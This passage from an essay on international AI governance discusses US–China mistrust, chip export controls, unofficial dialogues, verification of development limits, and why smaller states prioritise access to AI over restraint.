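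The US and Chinese governments have plenty of reasons to distrust each other. Before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal frontier AI (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts expected the new restrictions and political changes in Washington to test the truce (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

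Mistrust has not prevented talks. Brookings (2026), an American think tank that has long run unofficial discussions on AI and national security with Chinese experts, says that mutual interest has kept them going without mutual trust, even in periods of high tension. An alert channel can work on the same basis. A limit on development needs much stronger evidence that the other side is complying, and better verification could supply some of it. Reliable inspection tools should make governments more willing to discuss limits if mistrust is the main obstacle, but the tools by themselves would change little if the main obstacle is that Washington doesn't want to slow down.

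The two leaders also describe the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has stressed that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But "human control" can also mean Communist Party control over what AI systems tell people, so the phrase doesn't show that Xi fears a catastrophe. Two governments can sign the same statement about risk but expect different things to follow from it, and they may discover this only when they have to decide whether a particular incident is serious enough to report.

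### States that want access

Most countries have no frontier AI to restrain. Their governments often worry more about being left without chips, models and skilled people than about how fast American and Chinese labs are advancing. When China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi again raised the theme of shared rules and technical standards at the conference a year later.

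This helps explain why the larger meetings spend so much time on access and development. A government that hopes to get cheap Chinese open-weight models has little reason to support a ban on publishing them, even though attackers can use them too. Offering these countries safe access to AI might win their support for limits, as the Montreal Protocol's fund won over poorer countries. But their demands can't explain why the United States and China haven't agreed on a limit, since the two can negotiate one without them.
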